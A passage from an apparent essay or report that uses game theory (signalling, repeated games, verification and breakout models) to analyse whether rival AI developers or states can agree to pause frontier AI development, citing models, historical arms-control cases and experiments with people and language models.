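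A company with a low cost of racing sends a soft message even though it plans to race, because the message may get its rival to pause. A company with a high cost also sends a soft message, because a tough one would almost certainly start a race. A company with a medium cost worries more about pausing alone than about racing, so it sends a tough message. This usually leads to a race, but the company never pauses alone. If both companies send tough messages, each knows the other doesn't have a low cost of racing, so both can pause.

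Talk raises the chance of a joint pause from zero to about 88%. It works because the middle companies don't send soft messages, even though the liars still do. A company that hears a soft message therefore faces only about a 3% chance that the sender will race, and the chain cannot continue. The chance of a joint pause rises to about 96% if only one company in ten thousand always races, and falls to about 68% if one in a hundred does.

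Both companies must interpret the messages in the same way. If they ignore the messages, they race as before. They must also agree on how likely each cost is, and knowing one company's cost must not help predict the other's. Acharya and Ramsay study countries that are unsure how much either would gain by defecting alone, where the gain is the same for both. Each gets a slightly unreliable signal of this gain, so neither is certain whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Acharya and Ramsay find that small doubts of this kind can prevent cooperation and that talk often can't restore it. A country that means to defect still wants the other to cooperate, so its peaceful statements reveal little about what it will do.

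### Gestures that an exploiter would not make

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how a state that would keep to an agreement can earn trust by making a sacrifice that an exploiter would find too great to imitate.

Suppose Birch will pause only if it trusts Alder. A trustworthy Alder has stag hunt payoffs, so it gets 3 from a joint pause and 1 from a race. An exploiting Alder has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so it gets 5 if Birch trusts it and 1 otherwise. Being trusted therefore gains the trustworthy Alder 2 and the exploiter 4. Birch cannot tell them apart by a gesture that reduces both types' payoffs equally, because any loss large enough to deter the exploiter would also deter the trustworthy company.

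The gesture works only if an exploiter would lose more by making it than a trustworthy company would. Suppose Alder sells the spare chips it would need for a secret sprint. If Alder is trustworthy, it loses 1 because it has less capacity for ordinary products, and it ends up with 2, compared with 1 in a race. If Alder is an exploiter, it loses 4.5 because it also gives up most of the value of racing alone. Selling would leave an exploiter with 0.5, so it keeps the chips, and Birch can therefore trust a company that sells them.

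This assumes Birch understands the gesture and responds. If Birch races anyway, the trustworthy Alder is left with 0, so it should sell only if it is more than 50% sure Birch will respond by pausing. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a long-running argument over how serious such risks are. Offensive realists think states must assume the worst about each other, so even harmless ones end up competing. Their opponents think harmless states should always be able to signal that they are harmless by giving up enough to be believed, but not so much that the risk is too great.

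In a famous gesture of this kind, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations on 7 December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without asking for anything in return. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to force river crossings. He also promised to cut 10,000 tanks from Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union. These forces would have mattered most in an invasion of Western Europe, so a government planning one would have lost far more by giving them up than a government that only wanted to deter an attack. The plan also caused political trouble at home, and the chief of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, stepped down at the time of the speech.

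Kydd treats the cuts as part of a series of costly signals that persuaded the West. The response only partly fits his model. Many Western commentators welcomed the speech at once, but the incoming Bush administration ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union. Its national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over. Sceptics could point out that the cuts saved money the struggling Soviet economy badly needed, and that the Soviet Union would still have a large lead in tanks. American doubts faded further during 1989 as Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The signals followed one another so closely that it is hard to say how much the December speech achieved by itself.

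Experiments can separate these effects better, though with much lower stakes. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), Plous had participants play either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against an opponent following a set strategy. Participants stayed competitive in both games when the opponent stuck to the status quo, but when it took disarmament initiatives, they cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect this if gestures work by correcting a false belief about motives, since players in a prisoner's dilemma have no such belief to correct.

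### What conduct gives away

If talk and gestures don't reveal what a developer wants, a rival might learn it from years of watching. In the 1960s the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid a group of game theorists to study long negotiations in which each side's moves could reveal what it knew. Within that group, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how far a party should act on its private information when doing so gives the information away. Their work was later published as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

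In one of their examples, with Alder and Birch as the players, Alder has two sites but can do useful secret work at only one of them, and only Alder knows which. Each week Alder sends its staff to one site and Birch watches one. If Alder's staff are at the useful site while Birch watches the other, Alder gains a point and Birch loses one. Birch learns each week where the staff went, but not whether they achieved anything.

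If Alder always uses the good site, it has an even chance of a point in the first week. Birch then knows which site is good and watches it every week, so Alder gets no more points. If Alder flips a coin each week to choose a site, Birch learns nothing about which one is good. Alder's staff are at the good site half the time, and Birch is watching the other site for half of that time, so Alder averages a quarter of a point per week. Aumann and Maschler show that Alder can't guarantee more than this in the long run, so its best strategy is to ignore what it knows about which site is good.

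In other games, Alder gains by revealing part of the secret. Let b be the probability Birch assigns to one of two possible secrets, and let u(b) be what Alder can guarantee itself per round if it ignores what it knows. In another of their examples, u is 0 when b is 0, one half or 1, but 1 when b is one quarter or three quarters. If Birch starts at one half, Alder gets 0 whether it hides everything or reveals everything.

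But Alder can also choose between two opening moves at random, picking the first with probability three quarters if one secret is true and one quarter if the other is. Birch's belief then moves to three quarters or one quarter, and Alder gets 1 per round from then on. In general, the most Alder can secure in the long run is the value at b of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above u. (A concave curve is one that never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points.)

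These are games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so they leave out the shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe. They still show why a long record of good behaviour may be weak evidence of motives. An exploiter reveals itself only when acting on its real preferences is worth more than keeping them hidden. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, the ordinary company that imitated tit-for-tat behaved just like a sincere one until near the end. But hiding also limits what the exploiter can gain. In the two-site game, Alder keeps its secret only by wasting half its weeks at the useless site, so Birch benefits from Alder's caution even though it never learns the secret.

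### When the leaders change

What a developer learns about a rival's motives may go out of date, because motives can change with the people in charge. Suppose Birch is 95% sure that Alder's current directors are trustworthy. Each year, Alder has a 10% chance of replacing them, and any new group has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Birch can then be only about 79.5% confident that whoever runs Alder in four years will be trustworthy. If Birch needs to be 80% sure because pausing alone would be a disaster, its current 95% confidence is not enough for a four-year agreement. If Birch sees the directors leave, its confidence drops to 50% immediately.

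The side trying to learn what its rival wants can also change leaders. In May 1988 Reagan said he had been talking about "another time, another era" when he called the Soviet Union an evil empire. The Bush administration, which took over eight months later, had access to the same record but still wanted to judge Gorbachev for itself.

New directors may face the same investors, laws and dangers as the old ones, which will push them towards similar choices. Some gestures also limit what successors can do. A hostile successor to Gorbachev could have abandoned his aims in a day, but would have needed time to rebuild or bring back the tank divisions he had withdrawn before using them to threaten Western Europe, and this would have been hard to hide.

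## Do AI developers know what their rivals stand to gain or lose?

AI developers have to guess at their rivals' payoffs while unsure of their own. Nobody has won the race yet, so there is no past case to show what winning is worth, how long a lead lasts or how likely the winner is to lose control of its system. Even two companies with the same values and the same evidence could estimate the payoffs differently.

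### What the payoffs depend on

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, reduces these judgements to four numbers. In the report's model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses a careful pace or an accelerated one. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that stays careful while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

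Suppose that for Alder and Birch A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. A catastrophe would cost each company 40, and racing by either of them brings a chance r of one, so c is 40r. If both believe r is 2%, the payoffs are:

| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 6, 6 | 3.2, 7.2 |
| **Alder races** | 7.2, 3.2 | 5.2, 5.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If new evidence persuades both that r is 10%, and nothing else changes, the payoffs become:

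| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is now a stag hunt because c is greater than the *racing edge*, the amount a company gains by racing against a careful rival, ignoring the danger. The racing edge is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. When the edge is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes a stag hunt once the risk rises above 5%. In the stag hunt, a company should be careful only if the chance that its rival is careful exceeds the edge divided by c. That chance must be more than 50% at a risk of 10%, and more than 25% at a risk of 20%.

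People can reasonably disagree about each of these numbers. If followers can copy a breakthrough within months, B is close to A and there is little to gain from racing. With B at 9, the switch comes at a risk of about 0.6%. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about spreading their use through the economy. If so, the two countries would value coming second differently.

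B also depends on which company comes first. Alder might value second place at 8 behind a company it trusts and at 2 behind one it fears. With a risk of 2% in both cases, Alder would be in a stag hunt with the company it trusts and a prisoner's dilemma with the one it fears.

How much a developer stands to lose in a catastrophe depends on whose losses it counts. If Alder counts only the loss of its own business, which it values at 10, the switch moves from 5% to 20%. Abraham and colleagues note that a country may also be able to push more of the risk onto others than its rival can.

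### Which game is it?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries base their coordination on common knowledge of the global risks. If the United States and China both think the benefits of coming first outweigh the dangers, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes possible if both come to think the dangers are greater, but they would still need to verify each other's commitments, because each does best to accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate.

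Despite its title, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar structure, with a prisoner's dilemma when risk is low and a stag hunt when it is high. The dispute is mostly about how high the risk really is. The essay quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI and using it are the same act, and the loser cannot retaliate in time. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

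Under the essay's assumptions, 50% is the right cutoff only if the harm from a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning, and the cutoff falls as the catastrophe gets worse. Ash's point about retaliation is harder to dismiss because it concerns how much time a developer has to respond after a rival breaks an agreement.

The essay's main model treats losing as being as bad as winning is good. The essay adds that if losing is less bad, both sides prefer an open race when the risk of catastrophe is very low, which makes the game a deadlock. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −5 and a catastrophe −90, and each side has an even chance of winning. The game is then a deadlock below a risk of about 2.7%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%.

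A likely winner is also more inclined to deadlock. If losing is worth −10 but Birch has a 75% chance of winning, Birch prefers an open race to a joint pause when the risk is below about 5%. Alder, the likely loser, would prefer the pause however low the risk. The two could therefore disagree about whether to pause even if they agreed completely about the danger.

The game also depends on how quickly rivals can react. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when companies interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company's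 capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The results are:

| Rate of disaster | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but no lasting joint slowdown |
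| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and keeping pace with safety research |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety research, but not constant racing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms are in deadlock, since both earn more from racing than from slowing down together. Between 0.5 and 1 they face something like a stag hunt. There is no prisoner's dilemma between these two ranges, because a firm that speeds up gets no head start before its rival responds. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore harm to others, and cooperation would be easier if they counted some of it.

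Abraham and colleagues find a similar effect when the race lasts many rounds. Suppose the risk is 2%, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. Suppose also that ordinary profits until then are the same at either pace. A company that races alone for one round then gains only a tenth of the racing edge, or 0.2. If its rival responds by racing permanently, the company loses the 0.8 benefit of both being careful. Both therefore do better to stay careful, provided that each can spot the other's acceleration within a round.

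### A shared danger is only part of the payoffs

Abraham and colleagues ask for common knowledge of the risks, which is much less than common knowledge of payoffs because it covers c but not A, B or x. Their model cannot show whether common knowledge of the risks is necessary, because it assumes that both countries already agree on all four numbers. They leave incomplete information and differing perceptions to future work.

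Suppose it becomes common knowledge between Alder and Birch that racing carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 40 for each of them. The expected loss c is then 1.6. If Birch would value second place at 8, its racing edge is 0.5, which is less than c, and it is in a stag hunt. If it would value second place at 2, its edge is 2, which is more than c, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Alder doesn't know which value is right, so it can't tell whether Birch would keep to an agreement, even though the danger is common knowledge.

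If the danger were larger, Alder might not need to know how much Birch minds losing. If it is common knowledge that the risk is 10%, then c is 4 and Birch is in a stag hunt whichever value it puts on second place, so Alder knows that Birch prefers joint care to racing alone. Common knowledge of the danger can therefore replace common knowledge of the payoffs if the danger outweighs the largest racing edge either party could plausibly have. Common knowledge that the danger is small would only confirm to both parties that they should race.

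AI developers know some of each other's views on the danger of AI from public statements. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said it is probably not negligible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. China's leader, Xi Jinping, mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, although the essay says it is unclear how much to read into this.

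These statements make it common knowledge that several leaders say the danger is real. They don't establish that the leaders agree on its size, and a risk that is "not zero" is compatible with deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. They also reveal little about how much each leader values winning, and a leader who planned to exploit a pause would have reason to make the same statements.

### Does it help to know how capable a rival is?

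Inspectors who learn little about what Birch wants may still learn how far its work has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, suggested that this knowledge could make a race more dangerous. In the model, each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus s, the best performer wins, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

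Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, solve this model as a special case of their own. Suppose Alder and Birch are complete enemies, so e is 1, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The result depends on what they know:

| What the companies know | What they do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company's capability | Both take full precautions | 0% |
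| Only their own | Each sets s at half its capability, up to 1 | About 1% |
| Both companies' capabilities | The leader sets s equal to its lead, up to 1; the other takes no precautions | About 10% |

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If Alder leads by 0.3, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without letting Birch overtake it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The two companies' capabilities are within 1 of each other 19% of the time. When capabilities are private, the winner skimps on safety only if its capability is below 2. This happens 4% of the time, since both companies must be below 2.

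The model assumes that the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues instead give the better performer a chance of winning that rises with m, the decisiveness of the race. If Alder's performance is 0.5 better than Birch's, Alder wins 73% of the time when m is 2 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. In simulations with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, and safer when m was lower.

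Lower decisiveness adds danger by giving a company that is behind and cutting corners a better chance of winning, but it also encourages safety, because cutting corners does less to improve anyone's chances. When capabilities are public, companies that can see they are far apart take many more precautions in response, and only close rivals go on taking large risks. When capabilities are private, no company can be sure that it is far ahead or too far behind to win, so companies reduce their risk-taking less.

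It is uncertain how decisive the AI race would be. Emery and colleagues suggest that a lead would matter more if progress comes mainly from adding compute to known methods, and less if researchers don't yet know which methods will work. In their analysis, the danger is greater if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, partly because losers tend to be the companies that cut the most corners and partly because each company leaves some of the safety work to the other.

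In both of these models, developers choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what a rival does later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can respond, but secrecy can delay the response. A firm that can hide a new system until deployment can build a lead while its rival is still going slowly. With the figures above, where the boundaries were 0.5 and 1, the longest delay at which firms can still slow down together is about seven times as long when the rate of disaster is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company, could shorten the delay.

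A company that learns a rival is close behind can therefore be led to cut corners if it cannot restrain the rival. The same news can support a joint slowdown if each company will respond when the other speeds up. These models all assume that the parties know each other's payoffs, including how much each minds losing.

### What people and language models do in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they know the rules of a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time:

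| Own choice | Payoff if rival is Safe | Payoff if rival is Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

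The researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, appears to have chosen Unsafe more often than the other two groups, but the paper's description of this result contradicts its statistics.

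The structure of the game may explain why the maximum mattered so little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other chooses Unsafe just once, they win the whole prize instead of half, and their chance of a setback is only 10% even with a 90% maximum. This makes the race highly decisive in Emery and colleagues' sense, because a lead of half a step is enough to win.

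The strongest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The link was weaker in the preplanned analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Being behind clearly predicted Unsafe choices in only one version of the main analysis, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe.

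Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models and compared 420 records of their play with the 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

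A player can know the payoff rules and still be unable to work out what they imply. The researchers put 685 questions about the game to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. This is a small model, and the seven models in the comparison, which were not given the full test, may have understood the game much better.

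The players in both experiments were told the payoffs, so neither experiment tests what happens when rivals don't know each other's payoffs. The setback also harmed only the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. But the experiments show that players facing the same known payoffs can behave very differently, so even if Alder knew Birch's exact payoffs, it might not know what Birch would do.

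## How can verification replace knowledge of a rival's motives?

Alder can't easily find out what Birch wants, and Birch's aims may change under new directors. But Alder can try to ensure that Birch would expect to end up worse off by cheating, whatever Birch might plausibly want. Inspections do this if they are likely enough to expose a breach while Alder still has time to respond.

### When cheating stops paying

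Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed to pause, and Birch is thinking of secretly going back to work. Let C be what Birch gets if both keep the agreement, T what it gets from a breach that Alder doesn't answer, and R what it gets from an open race. Let q be the chance that Alder finds the breach and restarts in time, which puts the two companies in an open race. If Birch cheats, it gets R with probability q and T otherwise, so it does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

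C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T.

Solving for q gives

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

For example, if C is 6, R is 2 and T is 10, the required q is 4/8, or 0.5. At that level, cheating gives Birch an even chance of 10 or 2, which averages 6, the same as keeping the agreement. If T is 22 instead and q is still 0.5, cheating is worth 12 on average, so Birch will cheat. It complies only if q is at least 16/20, or 0.8.

If Alder thinks either value of T is plausible, it must demand a q of 0.8 to be safe, even though 0.5 may be enough to deter Birch. Alder therefore needs more verification because it doesn't know Birch's motives. It could settle for less and accept some risk. If Alder is 90% sure that T is 10 and sets q at 0.5, there is a 10% chance that Birch will cheat and a 5% chance that it will cheat without being caught.

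The requirement climbs steeply at first and then creeps towards certainty:

| Value of an unanswered breach (T) | Required chance of a timely answer (q) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 22 | 80% |
| 42 | 90% |
| 402 | 99% |

If Birch might think that a successful breach would win the whole contest for good, q has to be close to 1.

Whether inspections deter Birch depends on its own estimate of q. If Alder would catch a breach 90% of the time but Birch thinks the figure is 40%, Birch may cheat, and the agreement would then fail even though the inspections work. The two companies therefore still need some shared beliefs, but about inspections instead of motives. Shared beliefs about inspections are easier to establish because both sides can study and test the procedures.

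### What inspections cannot supply

No value of q is high enough to deter Birch from cheating if Birch prefers an open race to a joint pause. Suppose Birch expects to win the race, so that R is 7 while C is still 6. Even if Alder were certain to catch a breach, Birch would get 7 by cheating and 6 by complying. This is the deadlock case, and to rule it out Alder needs to believe that Birch prefers a joint pause to a race.

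A company's willingness to accept strict inspections is some evidence that it does not prefer a race. A company that does prefer one gains little by signing an agreement under which the other side would almost certainly catch it cheating at once, since it could race without signing. Under weak inspections, it might well sign in the hope of getting a head start.

Birch must also believe that Alder would respond to a breach. After finding one, Alder can restart or stay paused while Birch pulls ahead. If Alder thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe, it may prefer to fall behind. Birch can then cheat without causing Alder to restart, however good the inspections are. In Aumann and Brandenburger's result it was enough to know the other side's choice, but inspectors can only show Birch that Alder has paused, not what Alder would do after a breach. Birch has to judge that from what it knows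 of Alder's payoffs, so verification can't replace all knowledge of motives.

Each side must also expect the other to accept the evidence. Suppose Alder's inspectors would find a breach 90% of the time, its directors would believe the finding 80% of the time, and a restart would come soon enough 90% of the time. The chance of a timely response to a breach is then about 65%, which is too low to deter Birch if its T is 22.

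False alarms also do harm, because they make keeping the agreement less valuable. If there is a 10% chance that Alder will restart because it wrongly concludes that Birch has cheated, keeping the agreement is worth 5.6 to Birch instead of 6. With T at 10, the required q rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The agreement is worth even less to Birch if it suspects that Alder might invent a finding as an excuse to restart.

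Other penalties can make up for weaker detection. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if the members of an agreement cannot halt one another's AI development, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. If exposure reduced Birch's payoff by a further 10 through lost trust and trade, the q required when T is 22 would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. But Finke notes that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A party that expects a breach to make it dominant may not care much what others think of it afterwards.

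### How much checking is enough?

Arms control negotiators faced the same question and stopped seeking certainty. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, proposed a standard called effective verification. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, it required that the United States be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) divides this judgement into three questions: whether inspectors can overcome the violator's efforts to hide, whether the checks suit the other side's record and the consequences of a violation, and whether a timely remedy can reverse the damage. Because the second question considers the other side's record, even this standard relies partly on what a state knows about its rival.

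Nitze's standard doesn't require detecting small violations, and the inequality shows why this makes sense. A small secret project is harder to find than a large one, but Birch also has less to gain from it. If the small project gives a T of 7, Alder needs to catch it only one time in five. The agreement fails if some project is small enough to hide and large enough to be worth the risk.

Sources disagree about how large a covert AI project could be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that the search methods it reviews can't rule out with full confidence a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though hiding the larger one would be difficult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a verified agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox write in their summary of the plan that about 99% of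 the relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That would keep T low while the open projects are advancing, but during a pause even a slow covert project would gain on them.

People may also argue about how strict verification must be for reasons unrelated to inspection. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, such disputes often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. If Birch insists on near-perfect checks, it may fear that Alder's T is very large, or it may not want an agreement and prefer not to say so.

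### Breakout and the time to respond

A *breakout* is a secret or sudden breach meant to win an advantage before others can respond. The *response window* is the time between detecting a breach and the point when a response would come too late. If Birch needs twelve months of secret work to get decisively ahead, and Alder finds out after seven, Alder's response window is five months. That is enough time if Alder needs two months to restart. Finding out after eleven months would leave Alder only one month, which is too short.

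Early detection also limits how much Birch gains before Alder answers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series on AI chips with built-in verification, model this by assuming that the other side always discovers a breach, sooner or later. Joint restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth W, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that avoids one, cheating doesn't pay as long as

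W × (1 − d) × w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 (W) and d is 10%, a cheater needs at least a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie argue that the cheater's chance stays close to 50% if the other side finds out quickly. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, and a short head start could provide that. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model may understate the temptation to cheat because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe.

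Two countries that agree to limit AI development could use chips that either report forbidden work or block it. Blocking makes a breach harder, but a country that got around the block could gain a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted. Reporting alone leaves both sides with plenty of unrestricted computing power, so a country could respond quickly to its rival's breach, but the race that followed might be sudden and dangerous.

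A party can also leave an agreement openly, and a notice period gives the others warning. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build the data centres to house them. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might hold the members back while the outsider overtook them. A shorter one would give the remaining members less time to prepare for a departure.

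### Why the time to respond shrinks

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combined the compliance condition with a model of how fast a country could catch up in secret. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. Before the pause, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

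During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles a country's capacity for research every year. A secret project that starts later therefore needs to make the same amount of progress but has more computing power. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it started after 12 months of pause, and 5.74 if it started after 24. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year into it.

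Gan defines the response window as this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. The window starts when the breach begins, so detection and response must both fit within it. In the main example, restarting takes no time.

Each country gets 2.5 from joint restraint, 3.2 from an unanswered breach and 1.0 from a race, so the compliance condition requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. To work out how much monitoring this takes, Gan supposes that it produces an average of m findings a month during a breach. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the required rate of findings.

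Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27m, and neither will monitor if the cost exceeds the 1.5 it gains from restraint. That limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window the countries can protect at that rate is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The table shows what happens as the pause goes on.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Value of restraint after monitoring costs |
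|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement can't hold after month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months. If a restart takes two months, the agreement can't hold after month 10.9.

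The agreement can last longer if monitoring is cheaper or cooperation is safer. Halving the cost of monitoring lets it hold through month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, when too little time remains for a secret project to catch up before the pause ends. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the countries also agree to match each other's safety research, and can check this, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Plan A envisages a five-year pause, much longer than any of these periods.

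### How far to trust the clock

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from the gap staying fixed while compute grows. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the catch-up time would no longer fall.

The model assumes that both countries know all the payoffs. Suppose instead that each thinks the other might value an unanswered breach at more than 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged. If the highest plausible value is above about 3.9, the monitoring needed to deter a breach would cost more than restraint is worth, and the agreement can't start even with a full 12-month window. Halving the monitoring cost raises this limit to about 6.7. Verification can therefore make up for ignorance of a rival's motives only if the monitoring it requires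 costs less than restraint is worth.

The 32% chance of detection may also be too low. It is enough to deter a country with the assumed payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate they are willing to pay for.

Rivals that are closer together have less time. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so an agreement can't start at the baseline cost, though it can at half that cost. Between countries with equal compute and equally capable AI, a breach puts the cheat ahead immediately, so the prospects for an agreement depend on how big a lead has to be to be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress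 is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost, but if it takes twelve months' worth, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

Overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is so much faster once it restarts. The model therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival.

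The more dangerous a race would be, the more valuable restraint is, but the less credible the leader's threat to restart becomes. The main example puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, while the simulation starts at 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the simulated risk to 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement can last only until month 0.1.

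Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, and counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not any security a country loses by admitting inspectors. Even when all the conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so inspections can't start a pause by themselves.

### Trading technology for restraint

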